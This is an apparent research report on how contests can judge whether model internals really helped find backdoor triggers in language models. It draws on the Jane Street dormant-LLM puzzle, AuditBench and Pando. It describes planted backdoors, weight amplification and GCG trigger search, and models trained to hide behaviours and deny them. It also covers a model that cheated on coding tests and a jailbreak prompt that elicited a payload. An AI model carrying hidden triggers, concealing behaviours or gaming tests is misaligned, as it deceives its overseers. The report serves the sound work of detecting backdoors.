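### Random labels and decoy triggers

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by memorising its inputs. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

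A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have done nearly as well on the real task by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores "selectivity", and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one.

A judge who knows the trigger can adapt this test by choosing a decoy, an ordinary word that has no backdoor and is about as common in the queried inputs as the trigger. The judge relabels every input by whether it contains the decoy and retrains the probe. If the probe detects the decoy as well as it detects the trigger, its success on the trigger may come entirely from information about which words the input contains.

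A shuffled-label control has to leave the suspected shortcut available to the probe. Shuffling labels across all inputs makes the control too easy to beat, because no probe can predict those labels on new inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations at the same position in the sequence, because a probe could have scored well by inferring that position. The real probes still beat these controls by 26 to 28 points of AUROC on average. A judge could shuffle labels among prompts of the same length or topic.

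*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises random labels as a control because they can create a fairly trivial task that is unlike natural language and that a pure memoriser solves best. A single decoy word would have this weakness if the real trigger were any mention of a year after 2027, so another broad concept would be a fairer decoy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on random labels fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained network. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. Using several decoys is safer because a probe may fail on one simply because that word is hard to read from the activations.

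### Counting the data a probe needed

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. One of their methods imagines a sender who transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender transmits a small first block without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length in bits is

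L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability assigned by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that predicts well after few examples gives a short code.

For one layer of ELMo, a probe scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, a gap of less than six points. The code lengths were 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 bits for the random ones, a more than fivefold difference. The probe could learn both tasks, but it needed much more data to memorise the random labels.

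This measure suits triggers because each positive example takes many queries to find. In the invented case, a probe that works after five positive examples has used about 50,000 queries, while one that needs 100 has used a million. The number of examples needed varies with the type of trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) found that probes needed fewer examples to recognise triggers in an AI agent's observations than in a user's request.

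When positive labels are rare, though, the baseline should account for their rarity. Sending a million yes-or-no labels without compression takes a million bits. If one label in 10,000 is positive, a predictor that ignores the activations and always assigns that probability to a positive label cuts this to about 1,470 bits. A judge should therefore compare the probe's code length with 1,470 bits rather than a million.

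### Replacing the target's activations

The judge runs a substitution test on a probe by keeping the inputs, labels and probe type the same and replacing the target's activations with another network's.

The simplest replacement is a network of the same design with random weights. It has learned nothing, so a probe that does equally well on its activations must be relying on information in the input. Voita and Titov note that probe accuracy often differs little between trained and random networks, so the judge should also compare how many examples each probe needed.

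A probe on the target's activations can outperform one on an untrained network without relying on the backdoor. If the trigger is any year after 2027, for example, almost any trained language model will represent dates better than random weights do. The judge can test for this by training a probe on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a passage's content) from an unrelated model. If that probe predicts the labels just as well, the target's activations added nothing measurable. The target contributed only the labels, which came from its outputs, so the entrant's method amounts to black-box search followed by text classification.

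The unrelated model can score millions of new inputs without querying the target, whereas a probe on the target's activations needs one query per input. However, embeddings can lose exact spelling, so for a trigger like "SpyL4bb" the judge should also try a classifier that counts words or short runs of characters.

If a clean version of the target model exists, it is the most precise replacement because it differs from the target mainly in lacking the backdoor. Anthropic ran this kind of test on the model without backdoor training and got a null result.

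A probe that performs better on the target's activations than on all of these replacements may still be detecting only that the payload is about to appear. To rule this out, the judge can remove every input that set off the backdoor and check whether the probe still ranks partly correct triggers above unrelated text. Only a signal on the remaining inputs could have guided the entrant to a trigger that the search had not found.

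## What a written account of a method can show: the Jane Street puzzle of 2026

An entrant can also find a trigger through a hint, a guess or a run of trial prompts, study the model's internals afterwards, and write the account as if the internals had led to it. The submission then need not include the search, whereas with guided sampling and probes the submitted code at least contains the queries.

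In an invented example, an entrant tries common nouns until the 4,000th, "marigold", sets off the backdoor. The entrant then records activations with and without the word, finds a layer where they differ sharply, and shows that the difference points towards the token "marigold". The write-up begins with the layer and ends with a single confirming prompt. Every number is correct and can be reproduced with the code. An entrant who started from the activations could submit the same document.

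Internal evidence is easy to produce for someone who knows the trigger. A prompt that sets off a backdoor changes the output, so the activations must differ somewhere. Listing the ten tokens most closely tied to one matrix in each of 61 layers gives 610 entries, and someone who already knows the trigger will often find one that fits. Rerunning the code doesn't help a judge, because the code already contains the choice of layer and token. The entrant may not mean to mislead anyone, since researchers often present work in its logical order rather than the order they did it in.

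Jane Street's 2026 puzzle is a useful test of written accounts of a method because several entrants published theirs before they knew the answers. There is no evidence that any of them reversed the order of events in their accounts, and the puzzle had no known rule requiring white-box methods. But the accounts show how far a reader can trust a coherent explanation based on internals.

### The puzzle and its results

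Jane Street launched the puzzle in February 2026. It told entrants that each model had a hidden trigger that would cause dramatically different behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. Entrants soon worked out that the warm-up model was an altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and that the three large ones were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3. Both originals are public, so anyone with enough storage could subtract the original weights from the altered ones to see what Jane Street had changed. But Jane Street limited how many queries each user could send through its interface per day, as team member ricsonc explained in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*.

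Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants had found the warm-up backdoor. tushard reports that three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1 and that nobody fully identified those of models 2 and 3, whose triggers Jane Street kept secret.

The warm-up model's payload was the golden ratio, spelled out in English. Model 1's trigger was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The board used "O" for live cells and "." for dead ones. As its payload, the model worked through the cells and printed the next board.

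It is unclear how much the method counted towards the prizes. Entrants submitted written reports, and Kruger mentions that Jane Street described three winning approaches, so the organisers did look at how entrants reached their answers. None of the entrants mentions a rule about method in their accounts.

Even an official answer can be hard to confirm from the model's behaviour. In the discussion under ricsonc's notice, one entrant tested the warm-up trigger (the first 15 digits of pi) and shorter versions of it. The golden ratio appeared only eight times in about 1,200 sampled replies, and never when the model always chose its most probable next token. Casual mentions of pi worked, and a fill-in-the-blanks jailbreak prompt that didn't mention pi worked reliably. An entrant who reported the exact planted trigger might therefore have had weaker behavioural evidence than one who reported something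 else.

### Amplifying the weight difference

Several entrants solved the warm-up by exaggerating what the organisers had changed. If W_base is a matrix of weights in the original model and ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to it, the amplified matrix is

W(α) = W_base + α ΔW

Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the backdoored one. At higher values, the altered model may produce the payload without any trigger.

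Entrants shared results from this technique in *Warmup task*, a public thread that fremko started. At α of about 2, the amplified model identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's assistant. At about 5, it mostly repeated digits of the golden ratio. Another entrant got 16 correct digits at α = 3, but at 5 the digits went wrong after the fourth. Someone who stopped at 2 could have reported the Claude identity as the payload. Jane Street later said that similar behaviour in the large models was unrelated to its backdoors.

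Amplification gave entrants the payload, but they still had to find the trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by an entrant trained as an astrophysicist, describes guessing that the trigger was mathematical and trying other famous constants. A request for the first 100 million digits of pi produced the golden ratio. zxsimon and a friend instead used GCG, the gradient-guided search, to find prompts that produced the golden ratio. They started from random tokens and arrived at strings containing "pi", such as "(pi extraordinarily".

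zxsimon also found the payload by comparing the next-word probabilities of the warm-up model and the original Qwen, and repeatedly extending the text with words to which the warm-up model gave a higher probability than Qwen did. After about 100 tokens, several continuations contained the golden ratio. This method uses only outputs, although it needs a clean copy of the model for comparison. zxsimon ran it second, to check the result from the weights, but the finished account could have looked the same if the output comparison had come first.

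The public thread creates a similar problem, because once the golden ratio appeared there, an entrant could start from that clue without opening the weights. The astrophysicist credits the forum with the idea of amplification, but the write-up would have been just as convincing without that credit.

Some answers are better evidence of how they were found. *dicectf leadgate* describes a puzzle in which the model appeared to have been trained against printing the answer. Ordinary prompting failed, so the solver reversed the sign of the weight change, and the altered model printed a phrase with digits in place of some letters. A solver is unlikely to guess the exact spelling of such a phrase, whereas pi is an easy guess for anyone who has seen the golden ratio.

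### Three readings of model 1

Running an amplified 671-billion-parameter model is expensive, so some entrants analysed the large models' weight changes directly. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts and ranks them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far an input points in the direction v and adds a proportional amount in the direction u, scaled by σ. In an early layer, a solver can compare v with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The change is most sensitive to the closest tokens, so they may belong to the trigger.

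The astrophysicist had spent about a month on prompts and activations without success before turning to the weights on the last day. Jane Street had changed only the attention matrices, which control how a model draws on other parts of the text. The changes in layers 3, 4 and 5 were similar, and all three emphasized tokens containing "O" or ".O". The astrophysicist gave Google's Gemini lists of tokens and the results of prompting with them, and after a few rounds it suggested the Game of Life. Claude and ChatGPT, given similar tokens, found no pattern.

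The confirmation took only a few prompts. Given a three-by-three board, model 1 listed each cell's state, its number of live neighbours and its next state, then printed the new board. On both boards in the write-up, all nine cells follow the game's rules. The behaviour disappeared when the prompt began with "Solve this:" or used "X" instead of "O". When given the first board, model 2 only described its shape.

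Kruger applied the same decomposition to the same model and also saw many "." and "O" tokens, along with fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Kruger discarded all of these as common tokens that would appear anyway, and kept "October". In March, Kruger announced that the trigger was "Current date: October 2025" and claimed to have solved all three large models. After the results came out, Kruger left the original in place and added a correction saying that all three answers were wrong.

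zxsimon looked at many layers and found a third theme. In layers 36 to 59 of model 1, the closest tokens included "renewable", "cleaned", "energy" and the Chinese for "climate change". zxsimon could not turn this theme into a trigger and relied on amplification instead.

The table compares these accounts with one by tushard, who worked from prompts and activations.

| Account | Clue from model 1's weights | Claimed trigger | Main checks | Matched the official trigger? |
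|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* | "O" and ".O" in layers 3 to 5 | A grid of "O" and "." | Correct next boards; failed with other formats and on model 2 | Yes |
| Kruger | "October", after discarding "." and "O" | "Current date: October 2025" | Other months and years failed | No |
| zxsimon | "ODE", after amplification | A long string of tokens containing "ODE" | Comparable searches failed on other models | No |
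| tushard | None | Certain dates, times and greetings in the system prompt | Reruns; small changes to the wording | No |

The weights contained a good clue but no indication of which tokens to trust. The astrophysicist concentrated on early layers, because they are closest to the input, and on tokens that several layers shared. Kruger ignored common tokens as clutter because they turn up in many analyses. Both rules are reasonable and would look sensible in a finished report. Kruger explained the clutter as a countermeasure added by the puzzle's designers, but it included the actual trigger.

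Kruger's report was also the more polished of the two. It described a database of 5,131 logged prompts, a panel of five AI models that debated strategy, and an attention head whose weights had changed by 180%. Another entrant replied that Kruger had "completely solved the challenge". The astrophysicist's account was right about model 1, but it has many gaps. The astrophysicist can't remember whether the original DeepSeek model also received the board, could not test model 3 because the interface had failed, and never repeated the Gemini conversation from the start.

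### Why wrong triggers passed their checks

zxsimon's approach to the large models used far more queries than the astrophysicist's. Amplifying only some of the attention matrices made model 3 repeat "REF", and the same approach suggested "ODE" for model 1 and "Secret" for model 2. zxsimon treated these repetitions as the payloads and used GCG to search for triggers. Each run had 300 steps, with 128 candidates per step and four test questions per candidate:

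300 × 128 × 4 = 153,600 queries

This excludes the runs that computed gradients. The published run time was under an hour on rented hardware.

The resulting triggers passed two control experiments. When zxsimon swapped the payloads between models, for instance by searching for a "Secret" trigger on model 1, GCG did not reach comparable scores. It also failed to find reliable triggers for these payloads on the original DeepSeek-V3. In the second experiment, zxsimon ran the whole procedure on the ordinary Qwen chat model and its base model, and found no coherent payload.

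These controls are sensible, but they test whether a behaviour is peculiar to one altered model, not whether it was planted. Fine-tuning can change many behaviours besides the intended one, and amplification had selected "ODE" because model 1 was unusually prone to produce it. GCG was therefore likely to elicit "ODE" more easily from model 1 even if Jane Street had never planted it. The experiment on Qwen showed that ordinary chat training doesn't produce such a result, but did not show whether planting a different backdoor does.

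zxsimon had doubts before the answers came out. The warm-up triggers had included words related to pi, although the searches started from random tokens. The large models' triggers were mostly meaningless and contained pieces of the payload itself, such as "ODE" and "SecretSecret". A prompt that already contains a word can make a model repeat it, so these strings may have worked without touching the backdoor.

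Kruger's control had a different gap. Kruger tested whether a model would agree to say "I hate you" 100 times, a request it normally refused. Model 1 complied under "October 2025" but not under other dates. Kruger also asked for code that would give an attacker remote control of a computer, noticed that the original DeepSeek-V3 supplied it without any trigger, and rightly dropped that evidence. The write-up includes no comparison with the original model for the "I hate you" test. Kruger later attributed the compliance to the original model's willingness to play along with a role.

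The number of attempts matters too. Before trying dates on model 1, Kruger had tried at least 751 names, personas and prompt formats without success. Suppose, for illustration, that one harmless prompt in 500 happened to turn a refusal into compliance. A search of 5,131 prompts would then produce about ten apparent triggers. Each might work again when rerun but stop working when someone changed a word. Rerunning them would confirm that the effect was real, but not that anyone had planted it.

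tushard's main finding for model 1 was of this kind. Asked to write a login check, the model normally protected the password by hashing it, which means storing a scrambled version. It compared plain passwords instead when the system prompt gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, but not 2026. "Hello." had the same effect, and "bananas" did not. Removing a colon from the year prompt restored the secure code. These results are precise and repeatable, and they have nothing to do with the Game of Life.

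Two versions of this account survive. The same entrant, under the name tushardahiya, posted *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* before the answers came out. That post was confident that model 1 had "a real trigger family" and reported that model 2's activations revealed "a real internal branch" between prompts about spring and prompts about autumn. In the later version, which describes the same experiments, tushard says that the activations supported a difference in processing and that the findings may be false positives. The activation comparison was always weak evidence, since two prompts that produce different answers must differ somewhere inside the model.

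The model's output set the correct answer apart. A chatbot might drop a refusal or write careless code for many reasons, but it is very unlikely to respond to a bare grid with nine correct neighbour counts by accident. This is strong evidence that the astrophysicist found the right trigger. However, readers have only the astrophysicist's word on whether the search started from the weights or from a lucky guess.

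### Evidence of sequence

A dated log would help establish the order of events if it recorded each prompt and each analysis of internals, including failures and discarded clues. Kruger's software saved every prompt with its time, model and reply, so Kruger could in principle show when "October" first appeared in a prompt and whether the weight analysis came before it. But an entrant who keeps the log can also leave things out. An organiser's record of its own interface is harder to alter, but it doesn't cover runs on downloaded weights, and entrants could do all their work on the warm-up model on their own machines.

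Predictions recorded before querying are stronger evidence. fremko came close by publishing a conclusion about the warm-up trigger before the answers came out. For every token in the vocabulary, fremko measured how far the warm-up model's activations diverged from those of the original Qwen, and no single token stood out. To check the method, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen and repeated the measurement. Two single-emoji triggers ranked in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary, but an 11-token passphrase scored 0.91 on average against a median of 0.87, so the method could not detect it. fremko concluded that the warm-up trigger also had several tokens.

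The official answer matched, but most people would have guessed the same without looking at the weights. A useful prediction has to rule out nearly everything else. If the astrophysicist had published "a grid of O and . characters" before sending the first board, the later success would have been hard to attribute to luck. A prediction of "a date" would be much less useful, because the best-known published backdoor of this kind uses a date.

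An entrant can record a prediction without revealing it to rivals by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Changing the text changes the fingerprint, so the entrant can't alter the prediction later. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing it prevents rivals from hashing likely answers and looking for a match. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, the organisers recorded their own answer in a similar way before launch. Entrants would also have to reveal every prediction they had hashed, since they could otherwise hash 1,000 guesses and reveal only the correct one.

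A timestamp on the final entry is less informative. Ramanujan Machine, which runs a mathematics challenge, displays the names and times of submissions and requires entrants to share any code needed for verification. This can show who submitted first and whether the answer is right, but not how the entrant found it.

A sealed prediction proves that the entrant had the idea by a certain date, but an entrant with the weights could have searched privately beforehand. Sealed predictions are therefore strongest as evidence when the organiser controls all access to the model until entrants have sealed them, or when running the model privately is too expensive. Most entrants could not afford to run the large Jane Street models, but zxsimon rented enough hardware to run GCG on them.

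An explanation of a model's internals can be correct even if the entrant developed it after finding the trigger, and the entrant can test it regardless of how they found it. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, which covers an earlier puzzle that involved no backdoor search, the solvers claimed that 79 of 200 neurons detected two kinds of similarity and that the other 121 did nothing. They tested this by replacing each neuron's activation with one from another example where their explanation predicted a similar value. Under a separate heading, they described how they had found the solution.

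Because Jane Street has not disclosed the triggers for models 2 and 3, published guesses about them can still serve as predictions. The astrophysicist suspects that both involve software tools, partly because the marker that opens the assistant's turn is prominent in the first layer's weight change. The marker is weak support for this guess, because zxsimon found it at the top of that layer in all three models, including model 1, whose trigger has no apparent connection with tools.

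## Measuring how much the internals contributed

A written account can't establish what led an entrant to a trigger, but a judge who has the entrant's code can measure how much the method depends on model internals. The judge runs the full method, runs the best available method without internals under the same conditions, and compares the scores:

gain(q, s) = S_full(q, s) − S_black-box(q, s)

S is a score, such as the share of triggers found, and q is the query budget. The side information, s, is everything the solver knows without querying the model, such as a hint, the payload or a clean copy of the model. A matched baseline is a black-box method with the same q and s.

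The gain from using internals depends on the query budget. With unlimited queries, a solver could find any trigger by trying every input, so internals could add nothing, while with no queries only an analysis of the weights could find one. Nobody can try every black-box method, so in practice a judge measures the gain over the best one tried. Testing more methods can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged.

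### How unequal comparisons inflate the gain

In the earlier hypothetical case, where one random input in 10,000 triggers the backdoor, random sampling has a 63% chance of finding a working input in 10,000 queries and a 95% chance in 30,000. A program that records activations, ignores them and makes 30,000 random queries will seem to beat a 10,000-query baseline by 32 percentage points. An entrant can accidentally create this imbalance by not counting the model runs used to compute gradients, build a reference pattern of activations or tune the method beforehand.

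Hints can have a similar effect. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) describes six rounds of a game in which a red team altered one of two similar models and a blue team tried to identify it. In the first round, the altered image classifiers labelled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. The blue team's best method used gradients to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased a classifier's error, then compared the two models' performance on the shifted images. It identified the altered model 82% of the time. The red team then revealed that trucks made up 28% of the altered model's training data instead of 10%. When the blue team looked only at trucks, its accuracy rose to 100%. A judge might have credited the extra 18 points to internals if the gradient method had received this hint and other methods had not.

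A black-box method from the same round, which added random noise to the pictures, was right 58% of the time without the hint and 54% with it. The gradient method scored 24 points higher without the hint and 46 points higher with it. But random noise is a weak baseline, and the gain might have been close to zero against a stronger one, such as Dong and colleagues' query-only search for suspicious patches. The gradient method also never recovered the red triangle.

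The rounds with language models depended even more on hints. In one, the altered model confidently described cures for incurable diseases. The blue team identified this model at once because only it contained the extra layers that a common fine-tuning method adds. This clue came from internals, but it revealed only how the red team had packaged the model. The blue team found the behaviour by following a hint and asking both models for a story about a person with cancer, which the altered model was more likely to end happily. In another round, the red team trained a model to advertise the detergent Tide. Gradients, probes and disabling parts of the network were inconclusive, but prompts about laundry led the model to mention invented companies with Tide in their names. Studying attention patterns did help the team notice that emojis set off the promotions. These rounds are case studies and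 don't provide success rates.

Many methods also use a second language model to propose inputs or interpret what a tool finds, and a stronger second model can account for much of the result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

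With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding one of three black-box techniques, such as forcing the model to begin its answer with chosen words, left the success rate at about 35%. When a helper model wrote varied inputs for these techniques and the tool ran the target on all of them, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, although the agent still had only black-box access. An entrant who gave such a helper only to the white-box method could therefore report an increase of around 20 points that came from the helper and attribute it to internals.

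The best tools in AuditBench were black-box, but the comparison with white-box tools favoured them. Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much text the agent could write but did not count the tools' output towards that limit, so the helper could make many additional queries. Zhong and colleagues criticise AuditBench for not limiting black-box queries.

Comparing white-box tools with ordinary chat avoids the problem of the helper. Sheshadri and colleagues made this comparison, and the result depended on how they had trained the models. With a weaker form of training against confession, five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% for models trained on example conversations. With stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by about four points for both kinds of model.

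One of the hidden behaviours was close to a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model, with a black-box tool that made the target write the user's side of conversations. The users the target invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

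A helper can also fail to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. A low gain can therefore mean either that the internals contained nothing useful or that the helper failed to use what they contained.

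### Pando: equal queries and an equal helper

Pando, the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in April 2026, gives nearly every method the same queries and the same helper. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten attributes of a car, such as brand, condition and price, and decides whether to buy it. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the attributes. The simplest might be "yes if the car is used". The other scenarios involve choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

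A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, and another third learned to give a false reason based on attributes that the rule ignores. The rest learned only to answer. Zhong and colleagues varied the explanations because asking a truthful model for its rule may reveal as much as any tool. If a study doesn't control for this, a white-box tool can get credit for finding something that a simple question would have revealed.

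For each model, a solver was given ten random inputs with the model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more. Some solvers also received the output of one tool, computed on the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the new inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over all scenarios and rule sizes.

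| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, with voting trees instead of GPT | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

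Gradients here measure how strongly the yes-or-no answer responds to each attribute, and relevance patching uses a modified version of this calculation. When the model's explanations were absent or misleading, these two methods scored about 3 to 5 points higher than using the examples alone. The logit lens converts a layer's activations into predictions of the next word, and circuit tracing maps how features inside the network influence one another. Neither method gave a reliable gain, nor did sparse autoencoders. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model for its reasons worked best.

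The 90% confidence interval for each average is about plus or minus two points, so the gain from relevance patching is fairly convincing and the smaller gain from ordinary gradients is less so.

The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. The solver in the last row uses neither internals nor a language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten examples and takes a vote among the rest. Against this solver, relevance patching's gain shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.6 without explanations, and from 3.7 to 0.2 with misleading ones. However, the solver was built on the assumption that the rule is a small decision tree, while GPT-5.1 was told only to look for a pattern or rule. A matched test would give both sides this information, perhaps by using the relevance scores to weight the votes.

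Relevance patching was much better at showing which attributes mattered. On a measure that accounts for both missed and wrongly included attributes, it scored 78.4 out of 100 without explanations, compared with 61.6 for the examples alone. The solver still had to work out the thresholds, such as the exact price at which the answer changes, and ten examples are often too few to determine them. Similarly, in the SaTML contest, the weights showed which tokens were likely to be in a trigger but not their order.

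To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues tested what each tool's scores depended on. Whether the rule used an attribute accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but no more than about 2% of the variation in logit-lens or sparse-autoencoder scores. Logit-lens scores depended mostly on which attribute was being scored. A feature for a car's condition, for example, may be active whenever the description mentions condition, even if the rule doesn't use it. A probe that detects a word in the prompt can mislead a judge in the same way.

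The failures may also depend on how Zhong and colleagues trained the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the Pando models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and retrained 80 of them on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but Pando's negative result for the logit lens might not hold for less damaged models.

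Wang and colleagues also found that the effect of white-box tools depended on the planted behaviour. They trained models with hidden biases in medical reasoning and gave an investigating agent 15 turns, where each use of a white-box tool counted as two turns. All three tools helped the agent find a racial bias, but one of them, which steers the model's activations towards honesty, made an age bias harder to find.

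### Small budgets

A small query budget could be unfair to methods that use internals, because some need many model runs before they produce a result. Haselhorst and colleagues ran the suspect model about 15,000 times to compare its activations with a clean model's. A contest that allowed only 1,000 queries would rule out that approach, even if it worked well.

In Pando, though, internals helped most when queries were scarce. With three labelled examples instead of ten, relevance patching beat using the examples alone by about 10 points when explanations were absent or misleading, and the lead shrank as the number of examples grew. The gradients gave information about each query that the answer did not, which mattered less once there were many answers. A judge can allow for both possibilities by measuring the gain at several query budgets. For example, a method that needs 15,000 runs will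 show no gain at 1,000 queries but may show a large one at 20,000.

### A limit on what internals can add

Zhong and colleagues prove that the gain in accuracy has an upper bound:

gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

X is a new input, and Y is the model's yes-or-no answer to it. D is the record of queries and answers, V is any explanation the solver obtained by asking, and W is the output of the white-box tool. The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. It is measured in nats. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

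The proof starts with a solver who thinks "yes" has probability p. The solver should guess the likelier answer, and will be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A tool can improve this accuracy only by changing p, and the gain can't exceed the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that this average is at most the square root in the formula.

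For a gain of 5 points, 0.05 ≤ √(I/2), so I must be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. That is less than 1% of the uncertainty in an evenly balanced answer. This minimum grows with the square of the gain, so a gain of 10 points requires at least 0.02 nats.

A tool can supply much more information than this and still be useless for prediction. Suppose the solver is 90% sure of "yes", and the tool raises this to 99% half the time and lowers it to 81% the other half. The tool has supplied about 0.054 nats, and the bound allows a gain of up to 16 points. But the gain is zero, because the solver guesses "yes" either way.

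The bound compares the best possible solver that has W with the best possible solver that doesn't. Real solvers fall short of that, so a measured gain of 5 points doesn't prove that the tool supplied 0.005 nats. If the baseline makes poor use of its examples, a tool could help just by drawing attention to something already in them. In Pando, the voting program scored 2 to 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.1 using the same ten examples, although it was also given the form of the rule.

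The bound is also of little use for tools that can run experiments. A solver who can change the input or the activations and rerun the model may be able to observe the answer directly, so W could contain Y itself. For this reason, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, allowed their tools only to read activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. No one had planted any of the behaviours. Claude could use one of three tools that describe activations, up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and the result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. In a trigger contest, each run with altered activations should count as a query. Otherwise, an entrant could present unlimited experiments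 as analysis of internals.

### When the solver knows the payload

Finding a trigger is harder than predicting answers, because the solver has to produce the input. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers in language models whose payload was known. They searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the model's activations, makes it produce the payload on ordinary prompts. They then looked for the sparse autoencoder features most similar to the vector, expecting them to describe the trigger. They also tried a simpler method, using gradients to find the features that contributed most to the payload.

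These methods recovered all three simple backdoors planted in Llama 3.1 8B. For one of them, Hua trained the model and told Qin only the payload, the sentence "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search of the model's internals produced a shortlist of eight features, including one for astrological signs and one for divine guidance. Qin then used black-box tests to find the trigger, generating prompts that combined these topics and checking which ones produced the sentence. Qin correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

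The payload was a strong hint about the trigger, because someone looking for what provokes a complaint about pseudoscience might try astrology early. A matched baseline would ask a language model to suggest topics from the payload alone, then test the same number of prompts. Qin and colleagues report no such baseline, but they acknowledge that their payloads were related to the triggers, and they ran a partial check. On a model that refused to discuss fruit, the gradient method still found fruit-related features when they gave it only the words "I won't answer".

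The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The steering vectors made it warn about bananas, but their features did not point to peanuts. Qin and colleagues point out that an investigator could have just asked the model who should not eat bananas. The matched baseline might well have beaten the white-box method in that case.

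### Replacing the internals in a trigger search

A substitution test checks whether a program needs the target's internals. The judge runs four versions of the test, with the same code, budget and target outputs in each.

| Version | What the code receives in place of internals | What a lower score than the intact version suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The target's own values | (the reference) |
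| Scrambled | The same values in a random order | The method needs meaningful values |
| Another model's | Values from a clean copy or a similar model | The method needs information specific to the target |
| Removed | Nothing; the program chooses at random or from outputs | The internals help this program |

With GCG, for instance, the judge lets the program compute its gradients, then shuffles the resulting scores among the tokens at each position. The program still tests the same number of candidates but proposes them at random. *May I have your Attention?* found that random proposals are competitive with gradient-guided ones.

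In an invented example, an organiser trains 20 models with different triggers and allows 100,000 queries per run. With intact internals, the program finds 18 triggers. The table compares two possible results when the internals are scrambled. The intervals treat the intact and scrambled versions as independent. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if scrambling made no difference. This calculation uses only the models where exactly one version found the trigger, so it depends on which triggers each version found.

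| Found with scrambled internals | Difference | 95% interval | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 10 points | −13 to 33 points | 50% to 69% |
| 2 of 20 | 80 points | 52 to 90 points | 0.04% or less |

If the program still finds 16 triggers after the internals are scrambled, it can solve most of the 20 models by search alone. The internals might still have helped a little, but 20 models are too few to tell. Reliably detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points could take about 200 models.

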